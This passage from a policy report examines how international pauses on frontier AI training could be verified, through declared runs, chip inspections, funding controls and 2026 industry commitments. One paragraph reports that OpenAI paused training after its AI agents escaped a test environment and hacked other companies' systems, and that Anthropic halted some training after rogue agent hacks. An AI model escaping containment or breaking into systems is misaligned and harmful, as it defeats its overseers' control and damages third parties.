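Governments might accept advance declaration of training runs more readily than a limit on them, though Daley notes that a country expecting a permanent advantage from its lead would not want to give warning. Training could continue, but inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs matched their descriptions and that nobody was conducting undeclared ones. Verification would therefore take almost as much work and access as under a ban.

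A developer could still divide a run among several companies or countries, and inspectors would have to work out that the parts belonged together. Better algorithms could also produce a surprisingly capable model from a run too small to declare. Daley defends run size as a useful warning sign for now, not as a permanent measure of what AI can do.

### Why drafts move from runs to chips

Several other proposals control hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified rules for frontier AI from importing advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would regulate training more directly, through audits and strict oversight of development above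 a compute threshold.

A training run lasts for weeks and leaves behind a file, whereas a chip has a serial number and stays in use for several years. Few companies can make AI chips. One firm dominates the machines that print chips, another dominates the manufacture of processors, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could count almost every new chip before anyone used it.

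This resembles the control of nuclear material more than a test ban. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may use uranium for peaceful purposes if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues propose the same bargain for chips, which only members could buy and use, subject to inspection. A test ban gives its members no such reward. There is also a precedent for including Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. It is not a party to the 1968 treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

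The comparison with uranium is weaker once the chips are installed. If a government takes uranium from a power station to make a bomb, less uranium is left than the records show. But it can secretly train a model without removing any chips from their racks. Counting chips can reveal that somebody has moved them to a hidden site, but inspectors need power meters, network taps or other methods to detect misuse where the chips are installed.

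An AI data centre is also tied much more closely to the rest of the economy than a nuclear plant, since it may serve banks, hospitals, researchers and the armed forces. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other side's weaknesses. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are used for. The answers could also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites do secret work and how a leading company trains its models.

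Better technology may not help, because AI can extract more secrets from the same records, including those inspectors collected years earlier. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying provides less information, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more, and the first government then has more reason to fear spying.

Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country check what the systems have recorded. This approach has not been proven to work against a hostile state. The two sides could test such systems together before they negotiate. Seismologists and other experts spent two decades doing this before the 1996 test ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast for that timetable.

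The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may find this unfair. This arrangement would also leave the most doubt about the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat.

### Whether money could be the object

In 2014 and 2025, the US government could halt virus research by withholding its own money. No public agency has that power over frontier AI, because companies pay for it with money from investors, customers and their other businesses. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for one run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, not counting the experiments that led up to it.

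American public funding mostly supports work other than the largest AI training runs. Since 2024, a National Science Foundation pilot programme has provided researchers and educators with computing (House Science Committee, 2026). Ending it would stop university projects but not the largest runs. The government also buys from AI companies and could attach conditions to its contracts, much as the 2026 biology policy does with grants. Those conditions would influence a company only to the extent that it wanted the government's business.

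A cloud company that rents chips to a developer is most like the NIH, because it knows who is using its chips and can end the rental. But it also profits from the rent, may own part of the developer and may be training models of its own. Companies such as Google have their own chips, and a developer that rents could look for another supplier or, even more easily, replace an investor.

Governments could instead make the funding illegal. The MIRI draft forbids countries to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or to supply chips for it. It suggests that domestic enforcement could begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want a lawful, paid job. The commenter who wanted criminal penalties for spreading AI methods would go further and ban investment in AI research and salaries for AI researchers.

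Such a law would lack the main advantage of a funding pause, which is that the government can see the payments in its own accounts. Auditors could easily notice a billion-dollar rental contract. But a company that owns its chips pays nobody extra when it moves them from serving customers to training, apart from any change in the electricity bill, and auditors would miss a $1,400 experiment in any research budget. Payments for chips and data centres are the easiest to trace, so a ban on payments would work mainly as another way to control hardware.

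### Commitments made in 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Its new policy, quoted by Laird in PC Gamer, separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it can achieve alone. In June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that improve themselves. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in the report that one company's pause would achieve much less than a joint one, and that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. This proposal makes clear who should stop, but "development" could mean anything from the largest training runs to a small experiment.

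The Pacing the Frontier letter followed in late July, and 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories did not yet call for a slowdown, and the Center for American Progress notes that the letter did not define the methods of pacing.

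The closest the letter comes to naming an activity to halt is automated AI development, which would be harder to inspect than a training run. An AI system doing research mostly writes code, plans experiments and reads results, and its power use may look like that of ordinary work for customers. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter's argument and supported some preparation, including cooperation between national AI institutes on technical methods of verification.

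Two companies stopped some training that summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the start of September, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a partial halt at Anthropic. A company can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But competitors could not independently check either pause, since the same chips could have been training models, serving customers or standing idle.

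The US government had meanwhile restricted the release of models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A halt on releases is easy to check, because customers notice at once when a model becomes unavailable, and easy to end, because the company can restore access just as quickly. But it doesn't stop the company from training the next model or using the current one for its own research.

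In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Within days, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A slowdown is harder to verify than a halt, because an inspector can confirm that chips are off but cannot know how fast a company would have moved without the agreement. The parties to a slowdown therefore need a number that inspectors can check, such as a share of computing or a minimum age for the models that do research.

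On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could meet all four aims without stopping any training runs, though the independent checks could give inspectors useful experience.
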